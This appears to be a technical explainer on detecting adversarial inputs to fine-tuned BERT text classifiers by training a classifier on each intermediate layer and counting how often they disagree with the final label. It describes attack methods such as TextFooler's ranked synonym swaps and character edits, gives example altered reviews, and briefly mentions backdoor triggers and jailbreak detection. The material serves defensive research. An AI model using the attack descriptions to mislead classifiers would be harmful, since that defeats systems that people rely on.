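# Classifiers on the intermediate layers of a fine-tuned transformer, and disagreement between layers as a sign of manipulated input

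## Text classifiers, manipulated inputs and what a detector must do

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Many classifiers are transformers, neural networks that process a text through a stack of layers and predict its class at the last one. An attacker can often get the prediction they want by changing a few words or letters, and the change may look harmless to a human reader. Researchers in adversarial detection look for signs of such changes. One possible sign is disagreement between the network's final prediction and the predictions of small classifiers trained on the output of each earlier layer.

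### How a BERT-style classifier works

Researchers often test text attacks on BERT, a transformer that Google researchers released in 2018. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes, the smaller of which, BERT-Base, has 12 layers and about 110 million weights.

Before the first layer, BERT's software splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front. Each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers that encodes its identity and position. Each layer then replaces every vector with a new one of the same length. A layer uses attention heads to combine information from different tokens. For each token, a head computes a weighted average over all the tokens in the text, giving the most weight to those that match it best under a comparison learned in training. BERT-Base has 12 layers with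 12 heads each, 144 in all. The layer joins the results of its heads, runs them through a small feed-forward network, and passes the new vectors on. BERT is an encoder, so each token can draw on the words before and after it, whereas generative models of the GPT type draw only on what came before.

After the twelfth layer, the classifier uses a single vector, the one at the position of the classification token. Write C for that vector and W for a table of weights with one row of 768 numbers per class. The class probabilities are

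softmax(C Wᵀ)

where softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The class with the highest probability is the final label, whether it is right or wrong. With two classes, W holds only 1,536 numbers, so nearly all the computation behind the label happens in the layers underneath.

Those layers get their weights in two stages. Devlin and colleagues first trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, chiefly by hiding some of the tokens and making the network predict them, which requires no labels. Fine-tuning then adds W and trains it together with the pre-trained weights on labelled examples of one task. Any result in the paper takes at most an hour of fine-tuning on one of Google's Cloud TPUs. Fine-tuning also changes what the vectors encode. Devlin and colleagues note that C is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning.

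### What an attacker changes

A Rotten Tomatoes review advises readers to "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." A fine-tuned BERT correctly labels it negative, but changing "film" to "films" makes the label positive. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) use this pair in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* to show how small a change an attacker may need.

The altered review is an attacked input, or adversarial example: small changes have turned a correct final label into a wrong one. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, put the definition formally. Let F be the network, F\* an ideal labeller that is always right, x the original text and x′ the altered one. Then x′ is a successful attack if

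F\*(x) = F(x) ≠ F(x′)

and if x and x′ also pass a list of similarity tests, which differ from attack to attack. The tests carry a lot of weight here, because they are the only guarantee that the true label of x′ is still the true label of x.

Manipulated inputs include attacked inputs, texts with a backdoor trigger (a phrase that sets off behaviour planted during training) and instructions injected into a chatbot's prompt. A clean input is one that nobody has altered to mislead the model. A model can still misclassify clean inputs. For example, a BERT model with 86% accuracy on clean film reviews gets about one in seven wrong.

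*Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection* (Biju, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) is the main study of layer disagreement in BERT. It uses 11 attacks on its models, seven at the word level and four at the character level. Its examples start from two short reviews, "it's a charming and often affecting journey" and "a sometimes tedious film".

| Change | Altered text |
|---|---|
| Synonym | it's a charming and often affecting passage |
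| Antonym | it's a repulsive and often affecting journey |
| Word deletion | it's a and often affecting journey |
| Word reordering | it's charming and affecting a often journey |
| Character substitution | a sometimes tidious fylm |
| Character deletion | a somtimes tedios film |
| Character insertion | a sometimeDs tvedious film |
| Character reordering | a smoetimes tedoius film |

The antonym row fits poorly with the others because an antonym can change the correct label. A review that calls a film repulsive may well be negative, and if it is, a network that changes its label has made no mistake. Deleting "charming" raises the same problem to a lesser degree.

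Attackers can also manipulate longer stretches of text. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) lists phrase-level attacks, which translate a text into another language and back until the label changes, and sentence-level attacks. In its example of a sentence-level attack, adding a string of unrelated words after a favourable review turns the label negative, although the review itself is unchanged.

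Researchers rarely write these attacks from scratch. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) published *TextAttack*, a toolkit containing 16 attacks from the literature, each built from a goal, a set of constraints, a way of transforming text and a search method. Biju and colleagues used this toolkit to make their attacked inputs.

TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), is the most common attack in this work. It ranks the words of a text by how much the network's output changes when each one is deleted, then replaces them in that order with near-synonyms of the same part of speech, keeping only replacements that leave the sentence similar by an automatic measure. It stops when the label changes, and it needs only the network's output scores. On short film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words.

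Jin and colleagues thought that the altered texts mostly kept their meaning. Human judges gave original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time, though the altered reviews in that test came from attacks on an older kind of network, not on BERT. Later studies tested more directly whether the change itself preserves the meaning, with much worse results. In a study by Morris and colleagues, human judges gave TextFooler's texts a score of 3.28 out of 5, where 4 means "agree". When Morris and colleagues tightened the similarity tests to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

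In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to rate single word swaps in context. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5 on a 7-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved. An attack usually needs several swaps, and if each has a 24% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all three swaps in a text are acceptable is about 1.4%. Hauser and colleagues averaged over the number of swaps that real attacks used, and estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks, across TextFooler and three others, fail to preserve meaning. Their calculation treats swaps as independent, which they concede is false, and the standard is strict, since one bad swap disqualifies the whole text. Even so, the results make it hard to regard a typical TextFooler output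 as a harmless paraphrase.

This matters because a detector could score well on such texts just by picking up clumsy wording. The results of Yoo and colleagues suggest that only some detectors do this. On long film reviews, with 10% of clean texts wrongly flagged, a detector based on rare words caught 84.6% of TextFooler's texts but only 72.6% of those from the stricter version. A detector based on the vectors in BERT's last layer caught 96.6% and 98.8% respectively. A detector that uses evidence from inside the network therefore need not depend on clumsy wording, at least on long texts.

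### Flagging an input and answering it correctly

A defender can aim for detection, which means flagging a manipulated input whatever label the network gives it, or robustness, which means still giving that input the correct label. Liu and colleagues call detection defences reactive and robustness defences proactive.

Sometimes a defender only needs to flag manipulated inputs. Yoo and colleagues give the example of a company that classifies reviews automatically to learn what customers think. An attacker's text doesn't reflect customers' opinions, so even a correct label for it would distort the count, and the company is better off discarding it. Flagging is less useful to a service that has to answer every input, unless it has somewhere to send the suspicious ones.

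Defences against such attacks have often been only partly effective or required much more computation. When Jin and colleagues added attacked texts to BERT's training data, a new TextFooler attack still reduced its accuracy on film reviews to 18.7%, compared with 11.5% without the added texts. Hauser and colleagues got much better results on news items by training BERT on texts with randomly swapped words and, at test time, adding up its outputs over eight randomly altered copies of each input. TextFooler's success rate dropped from 85% to about 4%, while accuracy on clean text fell by less than one percentage point. The method requires eight runs of the network per input.

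When an attempted attack fails to change the label, the classifier has resisted it, but the input is hard to categorize for detection. Someone tampered with the text, yet it doesn't meet the definition of an attacked input. Most benchmarks leave out these failed attempts. When Yoo and colleagues included them, detection got sharply worse for the subtler attacks, which fail more often. Some failed attempts were almost identical to the clean text.

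### Measuring a detector

A detector usually produces a score for each input, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that do. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of clean inputs that raise no alarm.

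Suppose a test set holds 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean texts, and a detector flags 800 of the attacked and 100 of the clean ones. Its true positive rate is 80%, its false positive rate is 10% and its balanced accuracy is (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%. Now suppose the detector runs on a service that receives 10,000 texts a day, of which 100 are attacks, a base rate of 1%. It flags 80 attacks and 990 clean texts, so only about 7% of its alarms are real. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 99% of these texts but have a balanced accuracy of 50%, so balanced accuracy is less misleading than plain accuracy when the classes are uneven. Neither metric shows how many clean texts the operator will have to recheck each day, which is 990 in this example.

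AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Say three manipulated texts score 6, 4 and 1, and three clean texts score 3, 1 and 0. The 6 and the 4 are each higher than all three clean scores. The 1 is higher than the 0, ties with the other 1 and is lower than the 3. That makes 7.5 out of 9 pairs, an AUROC of 0.83. Ties matter more when the score is a small whole number, such as a count of disagreeing layers, because many inputs will share the same value.

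AUROC doesn't depend on the share of inputs that are attacked, so it doesn't show how many alarms will be false. Yoo and colleagues tested their last-layer detector on film reviews, first with about equal numbers of attacked and clean texts, then with roughly one attacked text to nine clean ones. AUROC barely changed, from 0.987 to 0.986, but the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are real, fell from 95.0% to 73.7%. Given the true positive rate they report, about four alarms in ten were false in the second test. Most services would expect far fewer attacks than one in ten inputs.

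High scores against a fixed attack are also weak evidence of how a detector will perform against an attacker who knows how it works. Yoo and colleagues modified TextFooler so that it kept changing words after the label had flipped, until the network gave the wrong class a probability above 0.9. Their detector's AUROC on BERT fell modestly, from 0.977 to 0.947, but this attacker knew only the general method and had no access to the network's weights.

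### Why earlier layers might disagree

Standard TextFooler stops as soon as the final label changes, and its search does not reward changes in what the earlier layers compute. The last layer might therefore predict the wrong class while a layer classifier, a small classifier trained on the output of one intermediate layer, still predicts the right one. The predicted class might also switch back and forth from layer to layer. Biju and colleagues built a BERT detector that counts such disagreements, and they cite earlier findings that the internal representations of attacked and clean inputs move further apart in deeper layers. The link between attacks and disagreement is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. Every layer classifier works from the altered text, so it could make the same mistake as the last layer. Layers may also disagree on clean texts, particularly ambiguous ones.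 Disagreement is a useful sign only if attacked inputs produce clearly more of it than clean ones do, which has to be measured.

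## Training a classifier on each layer of a frozen network

Researchers first fine-tune the network, then freeze its weights and train only the layer classifiers.

### The procedure

Biju and colleagues fine-tune BERT on a task in the usual way. They then freeze its weights and attach a classifier to every layer except the last, which already has one from fine-tuning. BERT-Base has 12 layers, so it needs 11 new classifiers.

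A layer classifier can have the same simple form as the classifier at the top. Write hₗ for the vector at the classification token's position after layer l. The layer classifier multiplies hₗ by its own table of weights Wₗ, adds one constant per class (the list bₗ) and converts the scores into probabilities:

softmax(hₗ Wₗᵀ + bₗ)

The training data are the task's ordinary labelled texts, with no attacked texts among them. Each text goes through the frozen network and yields one vector per layer, from which that layer's classifier predicts the label. The penalty for each prediction is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. Biju (2021), in *Sample-specific Attention Masks for Model Transparency and Adversarial Detection*, his bachelor's thesis on the same detector, averages this penalty over all N training texts and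 all n − 1 layer classifiers:

L = 1 / (N(n − 1)) · Σₖ Σₗ −log pₗ(yₖ | xₖ)

Here k runs over the texts, l runs over the layers from 1 to n − 1, and pₗ(yₖ | xₖ) is the probability that layer l's classifier assigns to the label yₖ of text xₖ. For example, a network with four layers has three layer classifiers. If they assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 to a text's correct class, the penalties are 0.69, 0.51 and 0.11, and the text's average loss is 0.44.

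Although the classifiers' losses are averaged, improving one classifier has no effect on the loss of the others, because they share no weights and the network underneath them is frozen. With linear classifiers, training amounts to 11 separate logistic regressions, one for each layer.

Biju doesn't make clear which labels the layer classifiers are trained on. He writes that they learn to predict the "target class", his name for the network's final label, but his formula uses the same symbol as the task labels in fine-tuning. The two differ only on training texts that the fine-tuned network gets wrong. If there are many of those, a classifier trained on the final label would learn to copy the network's mistakes and would disagree with it less often.

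The top classifier may work poorly on earlier layers because it learned to work with the last layer's vectors, and earlier layers may encode the same information differently. *Early Stopping Tabular In-Context Learning* (2025) compared training a separate output module for each layer with reusing the final module at earlier layers. It tested both on 34 small datasets in TabPFN, a transformer that classifies rows of tables. The separately trained modules did much better, and some matched the last layer's performance from as early as layer 5.

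For each new text, the network computes its final label as before, and the layer classifiers add 11 more predictions. The sequence of these 11 predictions is the text's prediction trajectory. For a film review, it might be "positive" at the first three layers and "negative" at the other eight.

### What the classifiers cost

For a task with two classes, each linear classifier has 1,538 parameters (768 × 2 weights and 2 constants). Eleven classifiers have 16,918, equal to about 0.015% of BERT-Base's 110 million. They also add only about 17,000 multiplications to a run of the complete network, which takes 6.6 billion operations according to *ACL* (Li and Zhu, 2026), a paper on training BERT with a classifier at every layer.

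Layer classifiers can need many more weights in image networks, whose layers often have far larger outputs. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) attached six classifiers to each of four convolutional networks, an older design for images. MobileNet grew from 3.4 million weights to 11.2 million, even after they had shrunk the layer outputs.

Adding layer classifiers to a frozen network cannot change its final label, because they read the vectors from each layer without changing them or the network's weights. An operator can therefore add the classifiers to a model already in service without rechecking its accuracy. Researchers can also be sure that an input that fooled the model before will still fool it, and that any disagreement they measure comes from the original model.

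### How accurate each layer is

Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020) used nearly the same method in *DeeBERT*, but to save time through early exit, which means stopping at an intermediate layer and answering with its classifier once that classifier is confident enough. They fine-tuned BERT with only its last classifier, froze both, and then trained the other classifiers. They minimized the sum of the losses where Biju minimizes the average, but the best solution is the same. They froze the layers because optimizing them for the other classifiers too would generally make the last classifier's output worse.

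Xin and colleagues measured each layer by forcing every text in a development set to exit at that layer. BERT-Base improved fairly steadily with depth. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but different pre-training, barely improved over the first few layers, then improved quickly and levelled off sooner than BERT. In the larger versions of both models, the last several layers added little, and performance sometimes dropped slightly. Classifiers near the top can therefore be about as good as the final one, while those near the bottom are clearly worse.

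How much worse a middle layer does than the complete network depends on the task. Li and Zhu report scores for the sixth of the twelve layers in a frozen BERT-Base. A classifier on that layer reached 90.8% accuracy on film-review sentiment, against 92.7% for the complete network. On judging whether a sentence is grammatical, it scored 44.7 against 58.5 on a correlation measure for which 100 is perfect. Plain linear classifiers would probably score lower, because Li and Zhu's classifiers have their own attention step and were trained with an extra objective that draws on the last layer.

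The lowest layers may contain almost no information that a classifier can use. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) tested the 24-layer BERT-large on deciding whether a sentence answers a question. It reports that at the first three layers, the probability given to the correct class was mostly around 0.5, which is chance with two classes. At the fourth layer, about 12% of the texts got a probability above 0.7 for the wrong class.

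*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025), a more qualitative study, is consistent with this. It inspected fine-tuned BERT models using sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's vectors down into separate features. At layer 12, one sentiment model's features responded strongly to a negative sentence and hardly at all to a positive one, whereas the features of BERT without fine-tuning responded broadly to everything. The study bases this on a few example sentences and reports no accuracies.

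Accuracy rises steadily with depth partly because of fine-tuning. Training a linear classifier on a frozen layer, known as linear probing, is a standard way to study networks. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 such tests on pre-trained vision and language models that had not been fine-tuned for the task. Probes were often most accurate before the last layer, and in language models a probe at a fixed point about 60% of the way up beat one on the last layer in most tests. They note that the first work on linear probing found accuracy rising with depth, but in networks trained for a single task. A fine-tuned BERT is closer to those networks than to the pre-trained models in the 2026 tests.

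### Frozen against joint training

The main alternative is joint training, which updates the network's weights along with the layer classifiers to reduce the combined loss across all layers. Early layers then learn to separate the classes themselves, whereas in a frozen network they learned only to produce features for later layers.

Kaya and colleagues compared frozen and joint training on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. For frozen training, they took networks that were already trained and trained only the layer classifiers, for 25 passes over the data. For joint training, they trained everything from scratch for 100 passes, giving the layer classifiers little weight at first and more as training went on.

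| Image network | Accuracy of the original network | Best layer classifier, frozen | Best layer classifier, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.6% | 59.3% | 63.1% |
| ResNet-56 | 53.9% | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Wide ResNet-32-4 | 60.3% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| MobileNet | 59.3% | 58.3% | 59.6% |

In all four networks, the best layer classifier was more accurate under joint training than under frozen training, by between 1.3 and 7.6 percentage points. It was always the sixth and last classifier, placed about 90% of the way through the computation. Joint training also improved the earlier classifiers. The second or third classifier reached about 80% of the original network's accuracy under joint training, compared with the third, fourth or fifth under frozen training. However, frozen training was much faster, taking about a third of the time per pass and a quarter of the passes needed to train the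 original network.

On BERT, the gap in the early layers can be larger. *RomeBERT* (Geng, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compared joint training of BERT-Base with the frozen recipe of Xin and colleagues. At the first three layers, joint training scored nearly 20% higher on two large datasets, one of duplicate questions and one of logical inference between sentences. The table shows the results at the fastest of three early-exit settings. The average number of layers used is the reported share of running time multiplied by 12.

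| Task | Complete BERT | Frozen: score (average layers used) | Joint: score (average layers used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 92.1 | 85.9 (3.7) | 86.6 (1.7) |
| Duplicate questions | 87.8 | 70.4 (2.5) | 81.6 (2.0) |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | 91.3 | 81.5 (4.1) | 83.8 (2.4) |
| Inference, large dataset | 84.4 | 75.9 (6.4) | 78.1 (2.5) |
| Inference, small dataset | 71.1 | 66.4 (9.4) | 67.5 (5.3) |

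The scores are accuracies, except for duplicate questions, where they are F1 scores. They somewhat overstate how well the early layers perform, because a text exits early only if a classifier is confident about it.

Geng and colleagues also trained the early classifiers to imitate the last one's probabilities, and adjusted the weight updates when the training objectives of different layers conflicted. Imitation alone can't explain the gap, because adding it to frozen training didn't improve results layer by layer. The adjustment had an effect much smaller than the gap. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from letting the network's weights change.

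Changing those weights can make the complete network less accurate. Shan, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models*, found that joint training reduced BERT's accuracy from 70.0% to 62.1% on a small inference dataset and from 92.9% to 91.9% on film-review sentiment. In their version, all layers shared one output classifier, which is a stricter constraint than giving each layer its own. Geng and colleagues kept the final accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, so a loss this large isn't inevitable. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) describes a compromise that alternates between updating the network and updating the layer classifiers, but this still changes the network.

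### What weak early classifiers mean for detection

A layer classifier that is less accurate than the complete network must disagree with it on some clean inputs, and the rate of disagreement is at least the gap in accuracy. If the network is right on 90% of clean texts and an early classifier on 50%, then the network is right and the classifier wrong on at least 40% of the texts. Even the best frozen classifier on Wide ResNet is 54.6% accurate, compared with 60.3% for the original network, so the two must disagree on at least 5.7% of ordinary test images.

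With two equally common classes, a classifier that guesses at random disagrees with the final label about half the time, whether or not anyone has altered the text. Three such classifiers would add an average of 1.5 to each input's count of disagreements and make that count noisier. A classifier that always predicted the true label would disagree with the final label on every attacked input, but on a clean input only when the network gets it wrong. Real layer classifiers fall between these extremes, and the ones near the bottom of a frozen BERT are closer to guessing.

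A detector could ignore layers whose classifiers give both classes similar probabilities. This would exclude most predictions from the first three layers of the BERT-large model above, but not the fourth layer's high-confidence errors on 12% of texts.

Joint training would strengthen the early classifiers, but it would also change the network being monitored. The new network's final labels may differ from the old one's, and attacks made against the old network may no longer work on it. Using a second, jointly trained network to monitor the first wouldn't solve this problem, because the second network's layers didn't produce the suspect label. Shan and colleagues also found that joint training makes the outputs of neighbouring layers more alike, which should reduce disagreement on clean inputs but might also reduce it on attacked ones.

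An operator who wants to keep the network frozen can still use stronger layer classifiers. Li and Zhu's classifiers shrink every token's vector to 64 numbers and apply attention across the whole text before predicting a class, and they clearly beat linear classifiers on the same frozen layers. But a classifier that does more computation may find patterns that the later layers never use, and its disagreement with the final label is then weaker evidence about how the network reached that label. Kaya and colleagues kept their classifiers simple partly so that they could follow how a prediction develops inside the network without interference from the classifiers.

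## Turning the layer predictions into scores

For BERT-Base, a prediction trajectory is a list of 11 labels, which has to be turned into a number before an operator can set an alarm threshold. The simplest scores are the number of layer classifiers that disagree with the final label and the number of times the predicted class changes from one layer to the next.

### Match, mismatch and switch counts

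Let n be the number of layers, ŷₗ the class that layer l's classifier predicts, and ŷₙ the final label. Write 1{…} for a term that equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The match count A, the mismatch count D and the switch count S are then

A = Σ 1{ŷₗ = ŷₙ}, summed over l from 1 to n − 1

D = n − 1 − A

S = Σ 1{ŷₗ ≠ ŷₗ₋₁}, summed over l from 2 to n − 1

In BERT-Base, A and D range from 0 to 11, and S ranges from 0 to 10. None of them requires the true label, so an operator can compute them for every incoming text.

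Researchers have used the same counts for other purposes. To get early exits that rarely change the network's answer, *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2021) defines the set of layers whose prediction differs from the final one. D is the size of that set. *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses A / (n − 1) to estimate how far to trust a generative model's answer.

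Biju and colleagues give their detector n + 1 numbers per text (13 for BERT-Base): the n − 1 labels, A and S. Their S counts switches only between layer classifiers, so it excludes a change between the eleventh classifier and the final label. Their main detector uses labels from an altered copy of the network with some attention heads exchanged, but they also build the same vector from the complete network, the simpler case assumed here.

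The two counts add little information to the labels. S can be computed from the labels alone, and A adds only the comparison with the final label. The counts are still useful when a detector has only a few hundred attacked texts per task to learn from, because it doesn't have to learn how to compute them. They also don't depend on how the classes are numbered, since they use only whether two labels are the same. The vector stores each label as a single number, so if four news topics are numbered 0 to 3, topic 3 looks further from topic 0 than from topic 2, although this difference is meaningless.

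### Three trajectories and a bound

Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and the final label is 1.

| Labels at layers 1 to 11 | A | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00001111111 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 01010101111 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 00000000000 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

The trajectory 00001111111 settles on the final label at layer 5. The trajectory 01010101111 has the same number of mismatches but keeps changing until layer 8, and only S distinguishes the two.

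With eleven zeros, every layer classifier disagrees with the final label, yet S is 0 because it doesn't count the only reversal, which comes after layer 11. Eleven ones would also give S = 0, so S alone can't distinguish complete agreement from complete disagreement. Counting the final label as a twelfth entry would help only a little, because eleven zeros would then score 1, the same as 00001111111. A detector therefore needs D to catch a reversal after layer 11.

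S is never more than 2D. At each switch, two neighbouring classifiers predict different classes, so at least one of them disagrees with the final label. Each classifier has at most two neighbours, so D mismatching classifiers can be involved in at most 2D switches. The trajectory 10101010101 reaches this limit, with D = 5 and S = 10. The trajectory 01010101111 has D = 4 and S = 7, one short of its limit of 8, because the mismatch at layer 1 has only one neighbour.

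A text with no mismatches therefore has no switches, and a text with seven switches has at least four mismatches. With two classes, S is also at most 2A, because every switch involves exactly one classifier that agrees with the final label. If D is 10, only one classifier agrees, so S can't exceed 2. A low S is therefore reassuring only when D is also low.

### What clean inputs should score

Biju argues that a clean text should look increasingly like its correct class as it moves up the network, so agreement with the final label should rise with depth. If so, a clean text should have a few mismatches in the lower layers and perhaps one switch, where the prediction settles.

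The expected number of mismatches depends on how often each layer classifier agrees with the final label on clean texts. Take these invented agreement rates for layers 1 to 11:

0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.93, 0.96, 0.98

Each classifier adds 1 minus its rate to the expected D, so the total is

0.45 + 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.07 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 2.33

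Clean texts have more than two mismatches on average, and three quarters of these mismatches come from the lowest five layers.

Real agreement rates can be higher or lower than the invented ones at the same depth. Schuster and colleagues measured them on Albert-xlarge, a 24-layer relative of BERT, with small classifiers on a frozen network. Agreement with the final label reached about 91% at layer 14 (58% of the network's depth) on film reviews and news topics, and about 93% at layer 19 (79%) on checking claims against Wikipedia. The invented rates reach 90% at layer 8 of 12 (67%), between the two. A count that is normal for one task could therefore be unusual for another, so an operator has to set a separate threshold for each.

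### Why mismatches come together

The expected D is 2.33 whether or not the classifiers' errors are related, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The spread of D around that average does depend on whether the errors are related, and the errors of different layers almost certainly are.

All the classifiers read the same text, and some texts are harder than others. Schuster and colleagues show an easy claim that every early classifier labels as supported by the evidence, and a harder one whose label changes between layers. Neighbouring layers also produce similar vectors, because each transformer layer adds its result to the vector it received, so a misleading feature at one layer tends to remain at the next. Finally, D compares every classifier with the same final label, so a mistake by the last layer alone can turn all 11 classifiers into mismatches.

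Two extreme cases with the same agreement rates show how much this matters. In one, the classifiers disagree with the final label independently of each other. In the other, they disagree at every layer up to a depth determined by the text's difficulty alone. The hardest 2% of texts have mismatches at all 11 layers, the next 2% at the first 10, and so on, while the easiest 55% have none.

| Clean texts | Independent errors | One shared difficulty |
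|---|---|---|
| Average D | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Standard deviation of D | 1.27 | 3.22 |
| Share with D = 0 | 6% | 55% |
| Share with D of 6 or more | 0.9% | 20% |
| Average S, two classes | 2.98 | 0.43 |

Shared difficulty lowers D for most clean texts and raises it sharply for a minority. To keep false alarms below 5%, an operator could set the alarm threshold at D = 5 if errors were independent, but would need D = 10 if difficulty were fully shared. Real networks presumably fall between the two, and the 11 agreement rates aren't enough to calculate the threshold. The operator has to set it from the distribution of D on real clean texts.

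The switch count S differs in that even its average depends on how the errors are related. If difficulty is fully shared between layers, a clean text switches at most once, however hard it is. Repeated switching would then suggest something other than ordinary difficulty, and S could help tell hard clean texts from attacked ones with the same D. If errors are closer to independent, clean texts switch about three times on average, and S is much less useful.

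### Which layer disagrees

D gives every layer the same weight. With the invented rates, a mismatch occurs at layer 1 on 45% of clean texts and at layer 11 on only 2%, but either mismatch adds 1 to the count.

If an operator also knew how often each layer disagrees on attacked texts, they could weight the layers accordingly. Let qₗ be layer l's mismatch rate on clean texts and rₗ its rate on attacked ones. For independent errors, the standard weight for a mismatch is

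wₗ = log( rₗ(1 − qₗ) / (qₗ(1 − rₗ)) )

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose attacked texts produce mismatches 50% of the time at layer 1, 50% at layer 8 and 4% at layer 11. The clean rates are 45%, 10% and 2%, so the weights are 0.20, 2.20 and 0.71. Layer 8 gets the most weight because its classifier usually agrees with the final label on clean texts and often doesn't on attacked ones. The layer 11 classifier is more accurate, but in this example the attack usually fools it along with the last layer.

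There is some evidence for a pattern like this. In image networks, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) found that an attack on one depth mainly changes predictions at nearby depths, so an attack on the final layer also affects the layers just below it. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tried to detect jailbreaks (prompts written to get a chatbot past its safety rules) in three generative models. It measured the uncertainty of the layers' predictions, not their disagreement with a final label, and found that this signal was strongest between about 50% and 85% of the network's depth and weaker at the last layer.

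Other researchers have learned the weights from data. Xie and colleagues sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and weighted each chain's vote by the share of layers that agreed with its answer. They then replaced the equal layer weights with weights fitted on 500 held-out examples per dataset, and average accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt style. Weights fitted on one logic dataset worked almost as well on the others. The gain is modest, and it is for picking correct answers. Spotting attacks may need different weights.

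*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) describes SelfChecker, a system that ignores some layers altogether and looks for wrong predictions of any kind in image networks. It assigns each layer a class by comparing the layer's output with that layer's outputs for training images of each class. For each possible final label, it then searches every combination of layers for the one that best identifies errors on validation data. SelfChecker raises an initial alarm when at least half of the chosen layers disagree with the final label, but a further check can cancel it. On average, the complete system flagged 60.6% of wrong predictions and 2.0% of correct ones.

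Such a search could easily overfit. A 16-layer network has 65,535 combinations of layers. The VGG-16 network tested on a ten-class image set is 92.2% accurate, so 10,000 validation images would yield only about 78 errors per class for choosing among the combinations. A BERT-Base detector would have fewer combinations, 2,047, but it would also need enough errors or attacked texts for each final label.

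A simpler option is to fix the shape of the weights in advance. *DISSECTOR* (Wang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier system for image networks, has layer weights that can grow linearly, logarithmically or exponentially, according to Xiao and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.998 on adversarial inputs. Xiao and colleagues compared DISSECTOR with SelfChecker on ordinary errors and found average F1 scores of 57.8% for DISSECTOR and 68.1% for SelfChecker. The two systems also get their layer predictions in different ways, so this comparison doesn't show that choosing layers works better than weighting them.

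A detector could also record where the layers disagree. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) records the first layer at which an image network predicts the correct class. A deployed detector doesn't have the correct class, but it could record the last layer whose prediction differs from the final label. That would be layer 4 for 00001111111, layer 7 for 01010101111 and layer 11 for eleven zeros. The patience counter in some early-exit systems similarly tracks how many layers in a row have agreed.

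### Which class the layers prefer

With two classes, a classifier that doesn't match the final label must predict the other class. If the input was attacked, the final label is wrong, so every mismatching classifier is right. With more classes, the mismatching classifiers may predict different classes. Suppose the final label is 1. The trajectories 22222222111 and 22223333111 both have D = 8, but in the first all eight mismatching classifiers predict class 2, while in the second four predict class 2 and four predict class 3. S only rises from 1 to 2, so it barely reflects the split. A detector could also use the number of classifiers that predict the most common alternative, which is 8 in the first case and 4 in the second.

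Xiao and colleagues also use the preferred class when SelfChecker suggests a replacement label. SelfChecker weights each class by how often the corresponding confusion occurred in validation, because some confusions are more common than others (a handwritten 1 looks like a 7 more often than like a 2).

More classes also raise the counts. A classifier guessing at random among C equally common classes disagrees with the final label with probability 1 − 1/C. Three guessing layers therefore add 1.5 to the average D with two classes, 2 with three and 2.25 with four. Random guesses at neighbouring layers differ at the same rates, so S rises too, and the limit S ≤ 2A no longer applies. Seven of the ten tasks in the study by Biju and colleagues have two classes, two have three and one has four, so raw counts aren't directly comparable across them.

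Even with two classes, a layer may favour one of them regardless of the input. On a set of true-or-false logic questions, Xie and colleagues found that the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B, a generative model, gave "True" a probability above 90% whatever the question. Such a layer's prediction differs from the final label on nearly every input labelled "False" and almost none labelled "True", whether or not the input was manipulated. Xie and colleagues corrected for this by balancing each layer's predictions between the two answers. A detector could instead use a separate threshold for each final label.

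### How confident the layers are

A classifier that gives class 0 a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 count the same in D. The obvious alternative is to add up the probability that each layer classifier withholds from the final label:

D′ = Σ (1 − pₗ(ŷₙ)), summed over l from 1 to n − 1

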